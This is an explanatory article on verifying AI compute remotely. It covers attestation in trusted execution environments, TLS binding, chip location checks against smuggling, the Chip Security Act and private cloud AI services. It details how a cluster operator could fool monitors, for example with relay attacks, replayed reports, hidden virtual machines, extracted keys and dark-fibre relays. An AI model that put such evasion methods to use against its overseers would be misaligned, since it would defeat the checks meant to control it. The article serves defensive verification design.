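# Secure remote querying of an AI cluster by outside parties, and the guarantees that would make its answers trustworthy

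## Who asks, who answers, and how a remote machine proves what it is running

In remote querying of an AI cluster, an outside party puts questions to a program running on someone else's computers and relies on the answers. The outside party, called the verifier, may be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or a rival state. The prover is the company or government that owns or runs the cluster and makes the claims that need checking. An embedded verification program, which is software or a device inside the cluster, observes the workloads (such as a training run or the answering of a prompt) and replies to the verifier. The prover owns the building, the machines and the network cables, and may want to deceive the verifier. As of December 2026, companies sell some of the parts needed for remote querying and have piloted others, but the designs meant for rival states are mostly unbuilt.

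Suppose two governments have agreed to limit the computation used to train any single model. One of them asks whether a cluster in a data centre on the other's territory trained a model above that limit last month.

An ordinary encrypted connection does not prove what software the remote machine is running. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic, hides the message from eavesdroppers and shows that the machine at the far end holds the key belonging to a certain name. A certification authority vouches for the link between key and name by issuing a certificate. In *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel*, a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which sets the internet's technical standards), Mihalcea (2026) points out that the certificate gives no assurance about the software behind the name,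 and that a compromised server can still present a valid one. The cluster could give false answers even without a break-in, because the prover lawfully holds the certificate and writes the program that composes the reply. The prover could write a program that always answers "no", and TLS would deliver that answer intact.

### What a trusted answer needs

Before the verifier can rely on the reply, seven things have to hold.

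- The machine is genuine. The reply comes from a real chip of a known make with its protections switched on, and no software is imitating one.
- The program is the agreed one. Both sides accepted a particular piece of code with particular settings, and the machine has loaded exactly that.
- The inputs are true. A program that adds up training operations is worth no more than the counts it receives, and doctored logs will produce a wrong total from flawless code.
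- The answer is fresh. It describes the cluster at the time in question, and the prover has not replayed a reply from a better week.
- Both sides keep their secrets. The prover does not want to hand over model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or customers' prompts. The verifier may not want the prover to read its questions, since they show what it suspects.
- The account is complete. Nothing relevant ran apart from what the program reported.
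- Silence has an agreed meaning. The two sides have settled in advance what follows when no answer arrives.

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z (2026) divides the problem into broader questions, modelled on nuclear safeguards. The prover declares its workloads, and the verifier asks whether the declarations are accurate, whether the workloads comply with the agreed policy, and whether anything is missing. Remote attestation, the field's central technique, works well for showing that the machine is genuine and is running the agreed program. With some care, it also provides freshness and secrecy. It does much less to ensure that inputs are true and records are complete, and most of the harder designs exist to make up for that.

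### The cryptographic parts

Remote attestation and the systems built on it use a small stock of standard parts.

- A hash is a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one.
- A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check who signed and that the message has not changed since. Key pairs also serve for secrecy, because anyone can encrypt to a public key and only the holder of the private key can read the result.
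- A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or device. In a certificate chain a well-known authority signs the certificate of an intermediate one, which signs the next, down to the single device. A checker who already trusts the key at the top can test every link below it.
- A nonce is a fresh random number that the questioner sends along with a question. A signed answer containing the nonce cannot be older than the nonce.
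- A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that one party hands over now and explains later. It fixes the data without revealing them. If the data are easy to guess, the party mixes in a random number first, since otherwise the other side could hash every likely guess and compare.
- A Merkle tree hashes many records singly, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. Someone who holds only the root can check that a record belongs to the set by means of one extra hash per level: about 20 for a million records.
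- A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter what is in it. In a common design the chip encrypts data on their way out to main memory and keeps the key in registers that no software can reach. The operator can still see when and where the program touches memory.

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application that programmers had to write for the purpose. Newer ones, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary software runs in them with little change. That makes them practical hosts for a verification program. Confidential computing is the use of TEEs to protect data during processing.

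### The exchange, step by step

Attestation begins at the factory. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, describes a device with a unique built-in key pair and a vendor certificate confirming that the key is genuine. The device signs statements about itself, and a remote party checks them against a policy. For a verification program in a TEE, the exchange goes as follows.

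1. The machine measures its own start-up. Code in read-only memory runs first, hashes the next piece of software, records the hash in a protected register and only then lets that software run. Each stage does the same for its successor, up to the verification program.
2. The program, now running inside the TEE, creates a key pair. The private key stays there.
3. The verifier sends a nonce.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce, the program's public key and the version of its own firmware (the low-level software of the chip).
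5. The verifier checks that the signature leads through the certificate chain to a manufacturer it accepts, that the measurement equals the reference value for the agreed program, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the firmware version has no known holes.
6. The verifier encrypts its question to the public key in the report. Only the program that the hardware has just measured can read it and reply.

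The register in step 1 does not simply store a list. If c₁, c₂, … are the pieces of software in the order of loading, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end, the register takes the values

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)).

Software can add to this chain but cannot remove or change what is already recorded. Malicious start-up software could record a false hash for the next stage, but the previous stage has already recorded the malicious software's own hash, so the final value will not match the reference. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, January 2023), the IETF's general architecture for attestation, works through an example with a read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating system kernel. The read-only memory has to sign its record of the bootloader or store it out of the bootloader's reach, so that the bootloader cannot alter it.

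Step 4 has a practical wrinkle. Chips often leave only one free field in the report for the user's own data, and the nonce and the key have to share it. The program therefore hashes them together. With AK for the attestation key that the manufacturer has certified, v for the firmware version, n for the nonce and pk for the program's public key, the report is

R = Sign_AK(m, v, H(n ‖ pk)).

The verifier knows n and receives pk, so it can recompute the hash and compare.

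*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) presents a design for a funding agency that scores applications with a language model. It lists three checks: certificate chain, measurement and nonce. Gloria Z adds a fourth, the firmware version, because researchers keep finding flaws in TEEs. Once a flaw is public, a machine on the old firmware can produce a report that passes the other three checks but should not be trusted.

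| If the exchange lacks | the prover can |
|---|---|
| measured start-up | load a doctored program and report the hash of the agreed one |
| a key pair made inside the TEE | make the key elsewhere, keep a copy and answer in the program's place |
| the nonce | save a good report on Monday, swap the program on Tuesday and replay the report |
| the public key in the signed report | attach a key of its own to a true report and read the question |
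| the certificate chain | sign with a home-made key, with no TEE anywhere |
| the reference measurement | run any program it likes on a genuine chip, correctly measured |
| the firmware check | keep a version with a known hole and use the hole to steal keys |
| encryption to the key in the report | let one machine pass the test and another do the talking |

The reference measurement takes the most work because, as the Trusted Computing Group observes, a hash means something only when it can be traced to an audit or to public code. Two parties that distrust each other would want to read the source code together, build the program separately and check that they get the same hash. Such a reproducible build requires them to fix every compiler, library and script in advance. Gloria Z notes that this is far from normal practice, because builds tend to pick up details of the machine that made them.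 The measurement also has to cover settings, since the prover could otherwise use a feature flag, environment variable or launch argument to change what the program does without changing the hash or attacking any cryptography. The prover also has a reason to want the joint reading. It is about to let a rival send questions into its data centre, and it will want to see that the program can give out only the agreed answers.

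### Attester, verifier and relying party

*RFC 9334* gives the roles the names that most later work uses. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence against reference values. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by granting access. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can sign evidence properly. In the cluster example, the prover's machine is the attester, and an inspectorate that does its own checking is both verifier and relying party. If instead a chip maker's online service appraises the reports and a treaty body reads the results, the treaty body has to trust the service as well as the chip.

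Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the attester first gets a signed result from the verifier, then shows it to anyone who asks. The passport model saves a round trip and works when the verifier is offline, but the attester can keep showing an old result after the machine has changed, until that result expires. The background-check model gives fresher results, but it reveals to the verifier who is asking about which machine and when, which is a real drawback if the verifier is a company in one of the two countries.

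For a device with many parts, such as a large router with many slots, the RFC describes a lead attester that collects evidence from the other parts and passes it all on. A cluster would need the same arrangement for thousands of machines, and the verifier would then depend on the lead attester for both the cluster's layout and the state of each machine.

Evidence can also reveal too much. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a report naming a weak firmware version helps an attacker target that weakness, and they suggest that an attester may first require the other side to attest itself. A prover could reasonably insist on this, because the verifier's computer will receive facts about the prover's machines, and attestation would give the prover evidence of what software will handle those facts.

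### When the connection ends somewhere else

A prover can pass the checks in step 5 and still cheat if the exchange stops there. It runs the agreed program in a genuine TEE on one machine in the cluster and puts an ordinary server in front of that machine. The verifier connects to the ordinary server and sends its nonce. The server forwards the nonce to the machine with the TEE and returns that machine's report to the verifier. The report's chain, measurement, nonce and firmware all pass the checks, but the ordinary server then answers the question itself.

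This is a relay attack, and it succeeds against any design whose report includes a nonce but nothing about the connection. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for protecting TEEs against physical attack, calls such designs weak. Robust designs also include something specific to the session, such as the server's certificate, in the signed report. The public key in steps 4 and 6 has the same effect, because the server in front can forward the encrypted question but cannot read or answer it.

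Most real services talk over TLS, which brings keys of its own, and there the link needs more machinery. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, propose that the TEE generate and hold the very key with which the server identifies itself in TLS. A TLS connection opens with two messages, ClientHello and ServerHello, and each side puts a new random number in its own. From these messages and the server's public key both ends compute a value that the draft calls the attestation binder:

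base = F(0, H(ClientHello … ServerHello))

binder = F(base, H(server's public key))

F is a mixing function already in TLS. The TEE signs the binder instead of a plain nonce, and the client computes the binder independently and checks that the two match. They won't match if the report comes from an earlier connection, because the random numbers were different, or from another, honest machine, because its public key is not the one on this connection.

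The scheme is weaker when the TLS software runs outside the TEE and only the private key is inside, because the prover's host could present any binder and have the TEE sign it. Sheffer and colleagues therefore require the TEE to check the binder against the key it holds. Some older TEEs cannot do this and will sign any value they receive. For these, the draft puts the check in a thin software layer outside the TEE, and the machine should measure and report that layer like the rest of its software. Even with the check, the protocol alone guarantees only that the TEE has the key. Only the quality of the platform and a review of its code can give assurance that the key was generated in the TEE and never left it, and that the TLS software does not leak the session's secrets.

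Those conditions have failed in practice. Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, was open to a relay attack in every version from 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD's and Intel's TEEs, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*). The flaw arose because the system tied its evidence to a temporary key but not to the TLS channel, according to the Croatian listing (CERT.hr, *CVE-2026-33697*). An attacker who extracted that key could relay or divert the session, and the client would accept the wrong endpoint. Evidence tied only to a key therefore protects the verifier only while the key stays secret, and tying it to the channel as well adds protection if the key leaks.

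In a related attack called diversion, the attacker steers the connection to a different genuine machine. This matters when the attacker can physically attack that other machine. Mihalcea asks for evidence tied to an identifier that the infrastructure provider has given the machine. In a treaty, the infrastructure provider is the prover, so the verifier could not trust it to assign the identifiers. *RFC 9334* has a more suitable option, in which the verifier stores the keys of individual devices and accepts only those. The usual practice is to accept every device a manufacturer vouches for. Inspectors could record the keys during a visit, but they would then have to monitor where the machines go.

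Standards for this are still being developed. The IETF has set up a working group to write them, and its charter, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for fresh attestation for each TLS 1.3 connection, tied to that connection. The group may add TLS extensions but may not change existing TLS messages or how TLS derives keys. As of late September 2026, the IETF listed one document that the group had adopted (Mihalcea's statement of goals and use cases) and seven related drafts that it had not. One use case in the statement is AI governance, in which a governing body checks evidence from AI agents while they run.

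The main technical dispute is over when to attest, and IETF's *Intra-vs-post* (2026) compares attestation before, during and after the opening TLS handshake. Sheffer and colleagues place it during the handshake, so applications need no new code and each side knows the other's state as soon as the connection is established. Connections that stay open for weeks are harder to handle, because TLS has no standard way for a server to authenticate itself again. The draft lists several remedies, the simplest being to close the connection and reconnect. Sheffer has also presented a design that attests after the handshake, as recorded in the minutes of a November 2025 meeting, IETF's *SEAT*. It uses an existing TLS feature called exported authenticators and also ties the result to the underlying channel. Neither design is ready to rely on, and the July 2026 version of the in-handshake draft states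 that its security properties still need formal validation.

One option for developers who cannot wait is TLSLatch, presented in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026). It ties the attestation to the state of the current connection and needs no change to the application, the TLS library or the certificates. Its developers tested it in a confidential virtual machine on processors from the Chinese maker Hygon. This shows that American firms are not the only ones whose chips can produce attestations, which matters for an agreement between rival states.

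### Reports about last month, and the meaning of silence

Even a perfect attestation on 1 December shows only that the agreed program is running that day. The prover may have started it that morning. To answer questions about November, the program must have run throughout November and left a record that the prover could not rewrite afterwards.

Scheduled reports can provide this. For example, the program could send a signed message every hour with a running number and the Merkle root of its log of workloads so far. The verifier stores each root. When it later asks about a particular day, the program produces the log entries, and the verifier checks them against the root it received at the time. The prover cannot substitute a different log, because the root would not match. It also cannot restart the program without the verifier noticing if the program makes a new key pair at every start,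 because the verifier would not recognize the new key.

A verifier needs to know that a report is recent. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many TEEs the only clock lies outside the protected area, under the operator's control, so the program's own timestamps prove little. The verifier can solve this by sending a nonce for each report, but it must then keep track of one nonce per machine. For a large cluster, the RFC describes a lighter alternative in which a distributor periodically sends the same new value, called an epoch ID, to all machines, and each report includes the latest one. As long as the prover cannot predict the next value, it cannot prepare reports in advance. Both methods date only the signature. The facts in a report may be older, so the program must collect them again before signing.

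A machine can attest to an acceptable configuration, change it, and change it back before the next report. More frequent attestation shortens the time available to do this but does not eliminate it. Mihalcea writes that, to the working group's knowledge, no current system can assure the other side that every configuration change complies with an accepted policy.

The prover runs the network, so it can hold back any message. It cannot forge a report, because it lacks the private key, or alter one without invalidating the signature, but it can let the good reports through and block the bad ones. If a missing report had no consequences, a prover with something to hide would cut the connection for an hour and blame a router. The agreement therefore has to treat a report missing at its deadline as an alarm, as serious as a report of a violation, so that the prover gains nothing by suppressing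 bad reports.

*RFC 9334* gives a small hardware example of this rule. A watchdog timer in a protected chip expects regular, fresh attestation results about the device's health and forces a reboot if they stop arriving. This is meant to defeat malware that keeps control of a machine by refusing updates. For a cluster, missing results might instead trigger an inspection visit or cause the chips to stop working. The Trusted Computing Group insists that the party who checks attestations must be able to grant or withhold something, because results that go into a log nobody reads do nothing for security.

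A strict rule is also expensive, since cables and attestation chips sometimes fail. AI supercomputers have hundreds of racks and almost no slack, according to the Trusted Computing Group, and one faulty signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected. A workable agreement would probably allow a short period for retries and treat longer silence as grounds for an inspection, without presuming guilt. Late reports only partly fill the gap in the record. No fresh nonces reached the program while the line was down, so the verifier cannot tell when during the outage the program wrote the reports.

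Fixed schedules also help the prover. If the verifier's program sends a message of constant length every hour, with only two possible values (all in order or not), it can covertly send little else.

### What attestation leaves open

A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether it works correctly. If the agreed code misclassifies some training runs as routine maintenance, attestation will still confirm that the agreed code is in place. An attacker may also exploit a flaw in the surrounding operating system to change the program's behaviour after the measurement. Designers respond by including less software in the system. The minimal system that Gloria Z describes contains a kernel, a start-up process and the application, without the remote login or package manager that an intruder would look for first.

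Verifying what software a machine launched also doesn't show what the machine did afterwards. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attestation, which certifies the software on a device, from proof of execution, which covers a particular run. For the latter, the verifier sends a challenge and names a function. Protected hardware monitors the function until it finishes and aborts if anything interferes. It then signs the challenge, code, input and output together, which ties the answer to a specific question and piece of code. On a small microcontroller board, the method added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to each run of an image classifier. This figure is no guide to the overhead on a cluster, because it was measured on a microcontroller and the threat model excludes physical attacks.

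Proving that the inputs are true is harder. Bicakci worries about "input silencing", in which the agency feeds the evaluator a filtered version of an application, and proposes a signed record that links the hash of the original file, the hash of the cleaned-up text, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the resulting score. An applicant who has kept the original can compare hashes and complain. This remedy depends on the applicant's independent copy, and the foreign government asking about November has no copy of the cluster's logs. Kiri and colleagues instead let the protected code read the sensor directly, so that the device's ordinary software never handles the data. The equivalent in a data centre would be a program that takes its readings directly from the chips or the network links.

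Finally, attestation covers only the virtual machine that produces it. The hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines on a server, can start a second one that runs a different model without monitoring. TEEs isolate the two machines from each other by design, so the verification program in the first cannot detect the second. The first machine's reports all stay valid while the second trains whatever the prover wants. Gloria Z roughly estimates that one per cent of a 10,000-GPU cluster, hidden in this way, would take about 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

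## Location checks on exported chips

The simplest question an outsider can ask about an AI chip is where it is. The verifier times the reply with its own clock, so the answer does not depend on the prover's logs. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but its rules govern sales and do not show where a chip ends up. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of chips from NVIDIA, the leading maker, reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. In the smuggling cases it describes, investigators worked out the chips' route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

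Inspections at the buyer's site can also fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that used non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. An inspector may mistake a replica for a real server, but the replica would fail a check that requires it to sign a nonce.

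### From delay to distance

A landmark, a server at a known location, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs it with its built-in key, as in the attestation exchange, and the landmark measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged such delay-based schemes the most promising approach.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If t is the round-trip time and v the speed of the signal, the distance d satisfies

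d ≤ v · t / 2.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 ms after the query was sent, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the machine that sent the query, because the signal had to travel both ways. The chip is usually much closer, since cables bend and both the routers and the chip itself add delay. A verifier who suspects a microwave link, where signals travel almost 300 km per millisecond, would have to allow 1,500 km.

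A chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur could be checked from a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away. A reply within 4 ms puts the chip no more than 400 km from Singapore, which rules out southern China, roughly 2,000 km away. A reply after 30 ms shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km, a range that includes southern China. The chip might have been smuggled, or it might be in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested connection.

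Reply times can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one, because the prover can always slow a reply by holding the message back. Slow replies to a landmark in Hong Kong therefore don't show that the chip is outside China. Proving that requires a fast reply to a landmark somewhere else.

More landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each one. If a landmark in Penang, on the other side of Kuala Lumpur, also gets its reply within 4 ms, the two circles overlap in a lens about 200 km wide and 540 km long. A prover who adds delay makes the circles larger, so the true position stays inside them. That protection disappears if the verifier treats each delay as an estimate of distance and looks for the best-fitting point, a form of triangulation that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes.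 The prover could then shift the estimate by slowing some replies more than others.

### Relays and copied keys

The physical limit is firm, but the verifier also has to decide how slow a reply may be before the chip fails the check. Honest replies vary, because they pass through the host's operating system, its network card and the public internet. Rajaraman and colleagues work out what this tolerance is worth to a smuggler. If T is the slowest reply the verifier accepts and T_min the fastest that an honest chip achieves, the smuggler can hide a fibre relay of length

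d_hide = v · (T − T_min) / 2,

or about 100 km for each millisecond of slack. Suppose the verifier accepts anything up to 20 ms from a site whose best time is 4 ms. A chip 1,600 km from the site could then pass, provided the smuggler has a fast, direct line to it. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use "dark fibre", cable that is already in the ground but not in use, for such a line.

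Rajaraman and colleagues propose reducing the slack by putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that replies bypass the host computer. In their simulations of 5G tuned for low delay, round-trip times for replies that weren't relayed varied by 2.6 ms, and the verifier rejected every reply relayed over 300 km of fibre. With ordinary 5G, it rejected every relayed reply only once the relay reached 2,000 km. They simulated only one device per cell, and the scheme needs newly designed chips and a private 5G cell at each approved site.

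The landmark measures the distance to whatever holds the chip's key, so a stolen key defeats the check even if the timing is perfect. A smuggler who extracts the key can leave it on a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur and ship the chip to Shenzhen, and the landmark will still receive fast, correctly signed replies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as the main security issue. According to Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), NVIDIA did not design its confidential computing features to withstand advanced physical attacks, and a laboratory with focused ion beams or laser scanning microscopes might be able to extract the keys. But each chip has its own key, so anyone smuggling a whole cluster would have to repeat the extraction thousands of times.

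Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of a graphics processing unit (GPU, the usual kind of AI chip) race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs between chips and changes with a random seed that the verifier sends. On 24 rented NVIDIA H200 GPUs, one run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of even one per cent in that time is 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel also acknowledge that a smuggler might overclock the chip to gain time.

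### Tests and costs

A small team has demonstrated the delay check on NVIDIA's H100 chip. They built the prototype in a few weeks from readily available software, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), which puts the method's general median accuracy at about 60 miles. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service that uses delay to locate internet addresses to within 100 km over a large fraction of the area it covers. Errors of that size hardly matter when checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

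*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a rented cloud GPU. Measuring points with published coordinates timed their connections to the machine, and the experimenters compared the results with its true site and 11 false ones around the world. The timings were consistent with the true site and ruled out all but two of the false ones. Of the 169 measuring points that responded, one recorded an impossibly short time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place, and the experimenters discarded it. The false sites were only candidates on a list, so the test provides little evidence about a smuggler who relays replies.

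Cost is unlikely to prevent location checks. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware work at under $1 million and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. But someone has to run the servers, and an adversary who takes one over can falsify the times it reports.

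The check also cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, since a chip has to be powered and connected to respond. A smuggler may never connect it. Here too, the rules have to specify how to treat a chip that doesn't respond. Avellar and Grunewald suggest one way to follow up, in which the regulator picks serial numbers at random and gives the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate.

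### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to agree to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act is not yet law because Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

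The Act may not lead to location checks based on signal delay. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, but it must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Signed replies to a landmark and periodic audits at the buyer's site would both qualify, and the department chooses which mechanism to require. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a buyer who knows the date could prepare for the visit. ZDNet Korea reported that the committee's version also lets the Commerce Secretary waive some of the rules if they threaten American competitiveness. Eastland's sources said that the bill changed little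 in the final negotiations.

### What NVIDIA has built

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence that AI chips had been diverted. By December, NVIDIA had privately demonstrated software that could locate them, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story in The Standard. Installation would be optional, and customers would use the software mainly to track their machines' performance. It would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as other internet services do.

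The product is now called Fleet Intelligence. A small program on the customer's server, called an agent, sends readings such as power draw, temperature and memory errors to a cloud service run by NVIDIA, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it sends. The software works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). That excludes the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips. The limit seems to come from the product rather than the hardware, because the H100 prototype relied on that chip's ability to sign.

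On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use the software to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. NVIDIA says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The announcement gave no starting date or list of covered chips, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company has not said what happens to operators that decline. The lack of a stated consequence is the most important gap because the software's agent runs on the operator's machine and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, the operator can switch it off or remove it.

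### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 prototype and NVIDIA's own product make "infeasible" hard to defend. "Untested" is fairer if it means untested against a determined smuggler.

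The industry also fears for its exports, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites NBC. In the same report, three security companies responded to this concern by telling Congress that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. The companies develop location technology and acknowledged that they would profit from the bill.

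The dispute over hidden access is more serious. In August 2025 NVIDIA argued that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). China's cyber regulator had just summoned the company over the H20, a chip sold in China. The regulator cited American experts who said NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). NVIDIA denies that its chips have backdoors.

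Supporters answer that a location check needs no such access. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that software experts agree NVIDIA could build one without weakening its products. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes further and claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only forbids reading the bill as requiring them. A manufacturer could still add one, and a later law could require it. Some researchers do want to link location checks to kill switches. In the 5G design, a chip that stops passing its location checks also stops computing.

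Changing the bill's wording would probably not satisfy China, since the chips would still report to servers run by an American company. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a method that would at least reveal less. A tamper-resistant device attached to the chip could contact the landmarks itself, possibly anonymously, and work out its own position. It would then sign only the statement that it is in a permitted area. The verifier would have to trust the device's clock, because a prover who could slow it would make every landmark seem closer.

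### Place and use

Even an honest and precise answer gives only the chip's location. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia without moving any of them, and the chips will still pass every location check. Voltgrid News reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of delay checks at about 20 miles at best. These checks may therefore also miss a move from an approved data centre to another nearby.

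The US government is handling remote use separately, with Commerce Department rules that took effect on 19 November 2026. Avellar and Grunewald rely mostly on paperwork to check who uses the chips and for what. For example, they suggest comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business, but they rate this method's effectiveness as low. For the two governments with a limit on training, the verifier already knows where the cluster is. The chips could pass hourly location checks throughout November while training a model far above the limit.

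## Private AI services whose servers users can check

The verifier needs evidence about a chip's software to learn what the chip is computing. Phones already collect such evidence from AI servers. Apple, Meta and Google each run AI services that process personal data in the cloud, and they promise that even their own staff cannot read that data. In these services, the company is the prover and software on the user's device acts as the verifier.

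Apple announced its service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone's own chip. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the end-to-end encryption that protects messages would not work here because the model has to read the prompt to answer it. A promise not to keep the prompt is hard for outsiders to check, and an engineer who turns on extra logging during an outage can break it by accident. Apple therefore built servers that have no remote login or general-purpose logging and that discard the encryption keys for their stored data at every restart. The phone's check is meant to establish that the phone is talking to such a server.

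### One request, from phone to server

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarize a long document and the phone passes the task to PCC.

1. The phone asks PCC's load balancer, the machine that spreads requests over the servers, which servers are free. It receives a short list.
2. It obtains each server's attestation and checks the certificate, which Apple issues only after inspecting the hardware.
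3. It compares the measurement in the attestation with a public log of PCC software releases and drops any server that does not match.
4. It encrypts the prompt with a fresh key, and encrypts that key to the public keys of the servers that passed.
5. One of those servers decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The load balancer and the rest of the data centre's equipment handle only encrypted text. The phone enforces the rule itself by withholding the prompt from any server that fails the check.

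WhatsApp's Private Processing, which summarizes unread messages and suggests wording, works in much the same way. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a server that creates a new key pair and a new report for each connection.

A large service spreads one request over several machines, and the user's phone does not check them all. With WhatsApp, the phone checks a front-end server, which then checks the machines that run the models. Google's brief on its Private AI Compute service describes servers that attest to one another in the same way. Apple's revised security guide also has servers validate other servers for the phone, according to a copy of its contents list at ConductAtlas. The user therefore relies on the first server's code to reject untrustworthy machines behind it. For WhatsApp, Meta reduces the risk that the front-end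 server applies lax or outdated standards by having the phone send its own minimum firmware versions, and the server applies whichever standard is stricter.

### Why the log is public

The phone needs a list of acceptable measurements. If Apple sent the list directly to each phone, it could send one person's phone a different list that included the measurement of software altered to copy prompts. With a public log, the phone would refuse to connect to a server whose software wasn't in the log, so Apple would have to enter the altered software where everyone can see it.

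A log of software releases works only if nobody can quietly remove an entry. The log is usually a Merkle tree, and its operator can prove that each new root covers everything under the old one. Outsiders have to keep the old roots and compare them with those other people hold, because the operator could otherwise show different logs to different people. Apple states that nobody can remove a PCC release from its log without detection.

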